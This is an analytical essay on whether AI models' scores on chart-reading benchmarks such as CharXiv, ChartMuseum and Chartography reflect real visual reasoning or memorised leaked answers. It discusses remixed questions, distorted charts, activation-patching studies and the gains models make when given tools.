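A gap between public and private scores can be hard to interpret when the two sets of tasks are run differently. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model completed 23.58% of the public tasks in Legal Agent Benchmark but 11.7% of the private ones. Anthropic ran the public tasks on its own software, while Harvey, the benchmark's creator, ran the private ones. Leaked tasks could explain some of the gap, but so could the software or harder private tasks.

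### Was the remix equally difficult?

Anthropic describes the rewritten items as about as difficult and ambiguous as the originals. That judgement matters because if the rewritten items were four points easier, a four-point benefit from memorisation would not show up in the comparison.

A remix could be easier than the original if its reference answers contain fewer mistakes. Surge AI, which makes benchmarks, believes many of the errors leading models still make on older chart benchmarks are really errors in the reference answers. Suppose four of the 100 original items have wrong reference answers and the rewritten items' answers are all correct. A model that reads every chart perfectly would score 96% on the originals and 100% on the remix, but if it had also memorised the four wrong answers, it would score 100% on both.

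An older model could serve as a control. The version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues tested for the CharXiv paper can't have trained on CharXiv's questions, so any difference between its scores on the originals and the remix would come from difficulty or chance. If GPT-4o gained six points on the remix and Mythos Preview gained only two, the four-point gap might be due to memorisation. The comparison would be imperfect because the same change in difficulty can affect a weak model more than a strong one.

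If a remixed question asks about another label on the same chart, a model could still answer it from memory. For example, it might have seen the same values in a table in the paper the chart comes from. Changing the image is a better test because the remembered answer can then be wrong, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 100 items have a changed image.

Knowing the contents of a chart probably helps less often than knowing the answer to the exact question. In the EvoChart study, models that had probably trained on ChartQA's charts still did badly on simple new questions about them. Those models were much weaker, though, and may have remembered less.

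Anthropic wrote the remix, ran it and graded the answers, and it had an interest in showing that its CharXiv score was sound. The system card gives examples of the changes but not the full set of questions, so outsiders can't judge whether the remix was easier than the original. Anthropic did disclose the leak when few others could have found it, and it left out MMMU-Pro because it couldn't run a similar test, so there is little reason to suspect it of rigging the remix. But people who write new questions can make them clearer than the old ones without meaning to.

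### Agreement with Chartographer

In Chartographer, Jiang and colleagues kept the CharXiv questions and changed the data. Here too, average scores did not fall compared with those on the original charts.

The two tests have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more useful. A model that remembers a chart's contents could use them to answer a new question about the same chart, but on Chartographer's altered charts that memory would usually lead to a wrong answer. Chartographer also tested many more models and came from a different team. Together, the results make it unlikely that memorised answers or remembered chart data explain much of the CharXiv scores.

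These results don't show that the effect is zero, because both tests may have made the items easier. Chartographer's redrawn charts were clearer than the originals, and the commercial models' 3.4-point loss appeared only in the comparison with the reconstructions. The remix has no such reconstructions, so if its new questions were also a little clearer, they could have hidden a similar loss.

The tests also covered different models. Chartographer didn't include Mythos Preview, whose developer confirmed the leak. Mythos Preview scores far higher on CharXiv than any model Chartographer included. The evidence that Mythos Preview doesn't depend on memorised answers comes mainly from the 100-item remix.

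### Right answers after wrong steps

Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (*ChartAgent*, 2025) came to suspect leakage while testing a system for reading charts. ChartAgent gives GPT-4o tools that isolate bars, separate pie slices and locate axis marks. GPT-4o chooses a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next, for up to 15 rounds. The system mostly skips this process for charts with printed values, because GPT-4o can read the numbers directly.

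The team used two benchmarks, ChartBench and ChartX, in which most charts have no printed values. They suspected that both had leaked into the training data of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These models sometimes gave the right answer despite mistakes in their working, and some answers were more precise than anyone could get by looking at the chart.

Suppose an unlabelled bar has a true value of 47.3, and a careful reader can judge its height to within 2 units. There are 41 values with one decimal place from 45.3 to 49.3, so the reader would give exactly 47.3 about once in 41 attempts. If a model gave the exact value for 10 out of 40 such bars, the result would be very hard to explain without exposure to the data. Someone would have to check the individual answers to find this, because the usual 5% tolerance accepts anything from about 45 to 49.7 and the benchmark score counts all of those answers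 as correct.

A few striking examples are much weaker evidence than a count like this. Models often write decimals even when estimating, and some of those guesses will be exactly right by luck. Chart data is also often made up of round numbers, so a model that reads "about 47" and settles on 47.5 will sometimes match the reference. Researchers would also need to count the precise answers that were wrong to tell whether exact matches are suspicious.

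Wrong steps before a right answer are ambiguous too. A model's written explanation isn't a complete record of how it reached the answer, and OpenAI shows users only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning. The model may have estimated the value well but described the process badly. Two mistakes can also cancel out, as when a model reads both bars 3 units too high and subtracts one from the other.

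Kaur and colleagues responded by making a new test set to reduce the risk of leakage. They used it to compare ChartAgent with ten models that were released around the same time as their work or had training data more recent than the benchmarks. These included o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChartAgent beat all ten by a wide margin.

This would happen if the other models had been relying on leaked answers, but it would also happen if the tools worked. ChartAgent can measure a bar's height, which the other models had to estimate. It also led the older models by 16 points on ChartBench, where no leak favoured it over them.

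A fall in o3's score between the old benchmarks and the new set wouldn't be enough to show leakage either, because the sets may differ in difficulty. ChartAgent, for example, scored 71.39% on ChartBench and 59.69% on ChartX. The best evidence would be o3 and o4-mini losing many more points on the new charts than models whose training data predates both benchmarks.

This suspicion is compatible with the CharXiv remix results. ChartBench and ChartX are different benchmarks, and Anthropic's test didn't include o3 or o4-mini. A few memorised answers, however striking, can also have no noticeable effect on a model's average score.

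### Chartography

Anthropic stopped using CharXiv as its main chart benchmark within months of the remix. It still included CharXiv in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but wrote that newer tests of practical tasks better reflect how professionals use its models. It replaced CharXiv with Chartography in the July card for Claude Opus 5 and used Chartography again in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1.

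Anthropic said it chose Chartography and the other visual tests in the July card because they resemble professional work. It didn't cite contamination. Surge AI doesn't mention leaked answers either. Its reasons for making a new benchmark include the older benchmarks' high scores, simple charts, short chains of reasoning and crude marking.

Professionals such as clinicians and engineers wrote Chartography's tasks and a step-by-step walkthrough for each, and other experts reviewed the tasks. One task is to find the height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile of a growth chart. The answer is 100.5 cm, and the accepted range is 100 to 101 cm. Under ChartQA's 5% rule, anything from about 95.5 to 105.5 cm would count as correct.

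Scores on Chartography are far lower than on CharXiv for the same models.

| Model | CharXiv, no tools | CharXiv, with tools | Chartography, no tools | Chartography, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% | 36.0% | 85.2% |

Mythos 5 scores almost 53 points lower on the new benchmark without tools, but it scores 85.2% when it can crop the images and run code on them. It must therefore be able to interpret most of the questions and answer them without having memorised the answers. Without tools, it mainly lacks the ability to read fine detail accurately enough, which CharXiv tests less severely.

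Even the gap of about eight points that remains with tools doesn't measure leakage, because some of Chartography's questions require specialist knowledge that isn't on the chart. In one, an engineer would know to use the lowest plotted value on a curve when the flow is below the chart's range, but most models extended the curve instead. CharXiv's questions were meant not to require such knowledge.

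Chartography is also not protected against leakage, because Surge AI has put all the tasks on GitHub and Hugging Face, where they can be collected for training data. If the published files include the experts' walkthroughs, a model trained on them could learn more than it would from a list of short answers.

Leakage would also inflate scores more on Chartography than on CharXiv, because models get more of Chartography's questions wrong. Memorising a random 10% of the answers would raise a score of 36% to 42.4%, but a score of 89% to only 90.1%. Better chart reading could explain all of the rise in Chartography's top score since its launch, but a remix of Chartography would be a more useful check than another remix of CharXiv.

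### Checks on later models

Anthropic reports no new remix or other contamination check on a chart benchmark in the multimodal sections of its June, July or September cards. The June card refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for how SWE-bench was screened for memorisation, but has no similar reference for CharXiv.

Mythos 5's CharXiv score of 88.9% therefore has weaker support than Mythos Preview's. The newer model may have trained on more copies of the questions, since people have had longer to repost them. Its score is 2.7 points above the 86.2% that Anthropic reports for Mythos Preview in the same card, but a 100-item remix couldn't show whether such a small gain came from memorisation or better reading.

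The June card also reports results for ChartMuseum and ChartQAPro without testing rewritten versions, though both benchmarks' questions have been public since 2025. Chartographer did test altered ChartMuseum charts, but only with older models.

In the July card, Anthropic did check for a different kind of leak in BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web. A model can find the answers online during the test, even if they were never in its training data. Anthropic blocked websites known to carry the answers, scanned the transcripts afterwards and marked any flagged problem as wrong. These checks depend on a record of the pages the model opened, and a model that recalls an answer from training leaves no such record.

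## Does a score earned without memorised answers show visual reasoning?

Suppose a benchmark is new and all its charts show invented data, so no model can have memorised the answers or the facts. A model could still score well by reading the numbers printed on the charts and doing arithmetic with them. This skill is useful and depends on the image, but it doesn't require judging the length of a bar or the slope of a line.

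### One chart drawn twice

The chart of four countries' populations in 2010 has two versions, both with bars and an axis marked at 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 billion. Only one has a number above each bar: 1.34 for China, 1.23 for India, 0.31 for the United States and 0.24 for Indonesia.

| Question | With printed values | With the axis only |
|---|---|---|
| Which country had the most people? | Find the largest of four numbers | See which bar is tallest |
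| What was India's population? | Read "1.23" | Estimate where the bar ends between 1.0 and 1.5 |
| How many more people did China have than India? | Subtract 1.23 from 1.34 | Estimate both bars and subtract, or judge the gap |

A text-only model could answer all three questions about the first version if someone typed out the names and numbers. The second version has no such numbers to copy, and its last question is much harder. The answer is 0.11 billion, and ChartQA's 5% tolerance allows only answers from 0.1045 to 0.1155 billion. A reader who misjudges each bar by 0.01 billion, in opposite directions, will answer 0.09 or 0.13 billion and get no credit.

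Most ChartQA questions are more like those about the first version. In *EncQA*, Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues (2025) judged that 81% of the benchmark's 1,250 human-written test questions could be answered from the text in the image alone. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 74.1% on ChartQA using only extracted text. When Tang and colleagues repeated that test on ChartMuseum, the model scored only 15.2% from the text, compared with 61.3% from the images.

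*Unraveling the Truth* (Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much printed values help. The study redrew ChartQA charts from the original data tables, with and without a number at each data point. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to simple questions about charts with several data series. Each percentage is based on 100 questions.

| Model | Original chart | Redrawn with values | Redrawn without values |
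|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 90 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94 | 86 | 67 |

GPT-4o did as well on the redrawn charts with printed values as on the originals, so redrawing the charts didn't lower its score. Its score halved when the values were missing. People checked that the questions could still be answered from the charts, but the study doesn't report how accurately people read them, and some values may be hard for anyone to estimate within 5%. Still, GPT-4o's high score on the originals poorly predicted how well it could read an unlabelled chart.

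### Visual questions in ChartMuseum

Tang and colleagues tested how models perform on charts with no useful text to read. They generated histograms, line graphs, scatter plots and other charts, and asked 13 kinds of question about them, such as which of several histograms have a long tail to the left. Each image contained three to nine plots, either in separate panels or overlaid. On histograms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily as the number of plots increased, while people's accuracy hardly changed.

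The people tested were some of the paper's authors, who knew the task well. The model's score could also have declined even if clutter didn't make each judgement worse, because the question asks for a complete list and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judges each histogram correctly 95% of the time will get all four right 81% of the time, and all nine right 63% of the time. A person who is right 99% of the time would drop only from 96% to 91%.

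ChartMuseum's own questions are about real charts. To get a human baseline, Tang and colleagues had groups of three annotators answer 100 questions that other people had written, and took the majority answer. The groups got 93 right, including 56 of the 57 visual questions (98.2%) and 37 of the other 43 (86%). The visual questions were, if anything, easier for people. With only 57 visual questions, the true figure for them could be anywhere from about 91% to nearly 100%.

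Models show the opposite pattern. These percentages are from ChartMuseum's public leaderboard, where "synthesis" questions need both text and visual judgement.

| Model | Visual | Synthesis | Visual or text | Text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 53.7 | 64.7 | 68.4 | 88.6 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.4 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 87.0 | 59.1 |
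| Qwen3-VL-30B, thinking | 38.8 | 47.4 | 57.7 | 82.1 | 49.7 |

Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap on altered charts. This gap can't be due to the visual questions being harder for everyone, because people did very well on them.

All of these models are now old. By July 2026, the top overall score on ChartMuseum was 86%, according to Surge AI, but the leaderboard doesn't break down scores by question type for models at that level. We can still calculate a minimum visual score, because 510 of the 1,000 test questions are visual. A model that scored 86% overall and got all 490 other questions right would still need 370 correct visual answers, or 72.5%. If it got a more realistic 90% of the others right, its visual score would be about 82%. Both figures are far above GPT-5's 53.7%, though probably still below human performance.

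Tang and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving out text questions. Only 6% of Claude's mistakes and 2% of Gemini's were in textual reasoning. The models more often picked out the wrong symbol or compared sizes wrongly. In 16% of Claude's errors, it missed an easy visual comparison, usually trying to estimate exact numbers instead or giving up.

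Converting a chart into numbers isn't a shortcut in the sense used here, because the numbers come from the marks and change with them. But it works poorly for comparing bars of similar height. A model that estimates both a 1.34 bar and a 1.33 bar as "about 1.35" can't tell which is taller, even if one visibly ends above the other.

### Comparing and measuring

Charts can represent a number by the length of a bar, the position of a dot, the area of a circle or the lightness of a colour, which designers call encodings. For EncQA, Mukherjee and colleagues generated 2,250 questions that combine six encodings with eight tasks. The data is random and the categories have names like A and B, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on six of the tasks, in percent. In the last two columns, the model has to count coloured marks or shapes.

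| Task | Length | Position | Area | Lightness | Colour category | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest | 99 | 93 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Find the outlier | 96 | 88 | 85 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
| List items above or below a value | 91 | 84 | 79 | 76 | 26 | 50 |
| Read one value | 38 | 54 | 20 | 16 | 96 | 96 |
| Calculate an average | 40 | 26 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Judge whether two series are correlated | 51 | 96 | 75 | 70 | – | – |

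GPT-4o could nearly always find the longest bar or the darkest circle, but it was bad at reading the value that the length or darkness represented. Area and lightness were the hardest to convert into values because they require matching a mark to a legend instead of following it to an axis. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 73% overall, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, but it was no better at reading values from bars (34%).

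Even 38% for bar lengths may overstate the skill. The data comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and an answer within 5% counts as correct. A model that always answered "50" without looking at the chart would be right about 38% of the time for single values and about 74% of the time for the average of five. GPT-4o did much worse than that on averages, so it wasn't just answering 50, but its attempts to read the charts were less accurate than that constant guess.

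The 50% scores for outliers are also misleading. Models were almost always right when the unusual category had very few marks and almost always wrong when it had very many. They seem to have treated only categories with few marks as outliers, which was correct for half of the questions. Increasing model size didn't reliably fix these weaknesses. Across InternVL2 models with 2, 8 and 26 billion parameters, performance improved little or not at all for many combinations of task and encoding.

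EncQA's published results cover nine models from 2024. The closest evidence on recent models is Surge AI's July 2026 analysis of errors on Chartography, its benchmark of professional charts. Surge AI tested 18 models, some at more than one reasoning setting. Models often found the right curve but misjudged its position, for example by reading a peak two gridlines too low. On a children's growth chart, one model followed the correct percentile curve but answered 101.5 cm, outside the accepted range of 100 to 101 cm. On a Sankey diagram, where the width of a band shows the size of a flow, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it.

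Recent models still seem to be better at comparing than at measuring. The best one scored 45% on Chartography without tools, but this doesn't show how often models misread charts in general, because Surge AI kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and some tasks require specialist knowledge as well as accurate chart reading.

### Blurred and restyled charts

Another way to test chart reading is to make the image harder to read without changing the data. In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) distorted ChartQA's images in ten ways, including blur, fading, warping and speckles.

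A ten-question survey of 42 people set the severity levels. Each person started with a heavily distorted chart and moved to milder versions until they could read it. The "easy" level is the strongest distortion at which at least 90% had answered correctly. The "middle" level is the one at which the most people succeeded. The "hard" level is the strongest distortion at which anyone succeeded, even if only one person did. The table gives four models' accuracy, in percent.

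| Model | Undistorted | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 |
| TinyChart | 83.6 | 77.9 | 57.5 | 28.5 |
| ChartAssistant | 79.9 | 48.3 | 38.0 | 24.9 |

The paper describes models as highly sensitive to minor distortions, with losses of at least 4% at the easy level. But in its own results, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o lost less than 3 points. At the hard level, where most people couldn't read the charts, Qwen2.5-VL still got half the questions right.

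Three models specialised for charts, including ChartAssistant, lost about 30 points at the easy level. Moured and colleagues suggest that training on clean synthetic charts may be the cause. However, the same models also lost 14 to 29 points when the chart was intact but the question had small errors such as typos, so much of their fragility must have a cause other than poor vision.

If a model's accuracy drops when charts are blurred, its answers depended on some detail that the blur removed, but the drop doesn't show which detail. Blur makes small printed digits illegible, so a model that only reads labels will lose accuracy, but so will a model that judges bar heights once the edges become unclear. The drop also doesn't show that the model misread the clean charts.

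A small drop in score when charts are blurred is ambiguous too. Blurring a chart doesn't change the right answer, so a model that recognises the chart and remembers the answer could still do very well.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed the charts' fonts, colours, legends and types instead of degrading them, and concluded that even the best models lacked robustness. GPT-4o scored far lower on the restyled charts than on the originals. However, most of the restyled charts apparently had no printed values, so a fairer baseline is GPT-4o's score of 43% on plain redrawn charts that also lacked them.

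By that standard, most changes of style didn't lower GPT-4o's score. It scored 49% with a different font, 48% with a grid, 45% with random colours and 44% with the legend moved. With 100 questions for each style, these differences are too small to mean much. The first three changes didn't affect Gemini 1.5 Flash either, but moving the legend lowered its score from 67% to 52%.

The largest losses came from changes that make values harder for anyone to read. On horizontal stacked bars, GPT-4o fell to 20% and Gemini to 30%. Most segments of a stacked bar don't start at zero, so a reader has to estimate both ends and subtract. Logarithmic scales lowered Gemini's score to 38% but hardly changed GPT-4o's (41%).

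*Chart-RL* (2026) used the same restyled charts to compare training a model to imitate example answers with training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Reinforcement learning did better on 18 of the 25 kinds of restyling, equally well on five, and worse on two (logarithmic scales and changes in the chart's dimensions). The largest gains were for changes such as hatching and legend position. A model's sensitivity to chart style therefore depends at least partly on its training.

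### How two models read a bar

Niu and colleagues studied what happens inside two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, when they read a bar chart. A vision-language model (VLM) splits an image into small patches and represents each patch as a token. Every layer calculates a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes.

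Suppose one chart has a bar that reaches 20, and a second is identical except that the bar reaches 25. The researchers run the model on the first chart and save the activations for the area around the top of the bar. They then run it on the second chart, but replace the activations in that area with the saved ones. If the model now gives 20 a higher probability than 25, the copied activations must carry information about the bar's height.

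To measure the effect, Niu and colleagues calculate a margin *M*, which is the log probability of the first chart's answer minus that of the second chart's answer. They compare the margin on the original chart (*M*ₒ), on the changed chart (*M*꜀) and after patching (*M*ₚ):

*R* = (*M*ₚ − *M*꜀) / (*M*ₒ − *M*꜀)

If the margins are 6, −4 and 5, then *R* = (5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.9. A value of 1 means patching fully restored the original preference, and 0 means it had no effect.

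The patching experiments used only a fraction of the study's 5,932 questions about charts with invented labels. For each kind of change, the team selected 500 questions that both models had answered correctly on both versions of the chart.

Copying the activations from around the top of the bar, where the two charts differed, gave an average *R* of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL. Copying them from the part of the bar that was the same in both charts gave only 0.33 and 0.49, even though that part covered more than twice as many tokens. The models' answers therefore depended mainly on where the bar ended, which is also where a person would look.

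The team then traced how the models use the legend to find the right bar. When they swapped two entries in the legend, the information that determined the answer was at first strongest in the legend. In the middle layers, it also appeared at the words in the question that name the data series. To test whether these two locations were connected, they restored the legend's original activations, which gave an *R* of 0.97 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. When they also reset the activations at the series name, *R* fell to 0.54 for Qwen and 0.70 for InternVL. Resetting the activations at the bar made almost no difference.

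The most revealing experiment combined information from different charts. Suppose a bar stands for 20. Making the bar one tick taller changes the answer to 25, doubling the axis scale changes it to 40, and doing both changes it to 50. The researchers ran a model on the original chart, but replaced its bar activations with those from the chart with the taller bar and its axis activations with those from the one with the doubled scale. None of these three charts has the answer 50, yet InternVL ranked the equivalent of 50 above the other three answers in 99.6% of cases, and Qwen did so in 90.8%.

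This is very strong evidence of visual reasoning, because the models combined the height of a bar with the scale of an axis to get a value that none of the charts showed. But the study covers only two fairly small models and simple vertical bar charts with whole-number values. It also includes only charts that the models read correctly. For the last experiment, the team generated 10,000 sets of four charts, and both models answered all four correctly in 4,903 sets.

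Because the labels were invented, the models also had no memorised answers to use. They might use the bars less if a chart had a familiar title and real country names. Outsiders can't run the same experiment on the leading commercial models because only the developers can access those models' activations.

### Scores with tools

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% on CharXiv Reasoning without tools and 78.9% when it could crop the images and analyse them with code.

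On the population chart without printed values, a model with tools can measure the bars in pixels. Suppose its code finds the zero line at pixel row 400, the 1.5 billion gridline at row 100 and the top of China's bar at row 132. The bar is then 268 pixels tall and the gridline is 300 pixels above zero, so the population is 1.5 × 268/300 = 1.34 billion.

This answer comes from the marks and would change correctly if the bar changed, so it counts as visual reasoning by the definition used here. The model has to find the right bar, choose the reference points and decide what to calculate, while the software does the precise measuring. A score with tools therefore measures the model and the software together. That score is more relevant to an analyst whose chatbot can run code, but the score without tools better measures what the model can read from a chart unaided.

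Models with tools also spend longer on each question, which could explain some of the gain, but results for Claude Opus 4.8 on Chartography suggest that extra thinking contributes little. In Surge AI's tests without tools, raising the model's reasoning effort to the maximum improved its score from 11.3% to 15.9%. In Anthropic's tests, adding tools raised it from 17.0% to 75.0%. Surge AI also noticed that when the model reasoned for longer, it often kept an early misreading and worked out the consequences of the wrong value instead of looking at the chart again.

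Memorised answers are unlikely to explain a gain from tools, because the model has the same memory with or without tools. Enlarging a title could conceivably help a model recognise a chart, but a much simpler explanation is that tools help it measure and magnify the marks. The exact size of Opus 4.6's gain is less certain, because the grading change that lowered its CharXiv score may have lowered it by a different number of points with tools than without.

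### The case that current models read charts

Some of the best evidence that current models read charts comes from Mercor, which extended CharXiv with held-out questions.

| Model | Original CharXiv | Mercor's extended benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored even higher on the extended benchmark, at 86.4%. If the new questions stayed out of the training data, scores this high can't come from memorised answers. Guessing is also a poor explanation, because GPT-4o got only 10.8% of CharXiv's reasoning questions right without the charts. The models will have read some answers from text in the figures, but scientific figures seldom print the value of every point.

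The drop of 9 to 12 points could mean that the models had memorised part of the original benchmark. But assuming the two sets were equally difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol would need to have memorised about 54% of the original answers, and GPT-5.5 about 69%, for memorisation to explain the whole drop, which seems too high. GPT-5.4 Pro was one of the three models that scored slightly higher on Anthropic's rewritten CharXiv items than on the originals. Harder questions or mistakes in the new reference answers could easily account for much of the drop.

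ChartMuseum supports the same conclusion. Its questions have at least four possible answers, so a visual score of 72.5% or more is far above what guessing would achieve. The questions are public and may have leaked, and commercial models lost 12 points on average when Jiang and colleagues altered the charts. But GPT-4.1, which is older than the benchmark, lost about as much, so memorised questions are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

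The mistakes on Chartography are also what we would expect from models that read charts imperfectly. A model that didn't use the image would be unlikely to choose the correct percentile curve and then miss the accepted range by half a centimetre.
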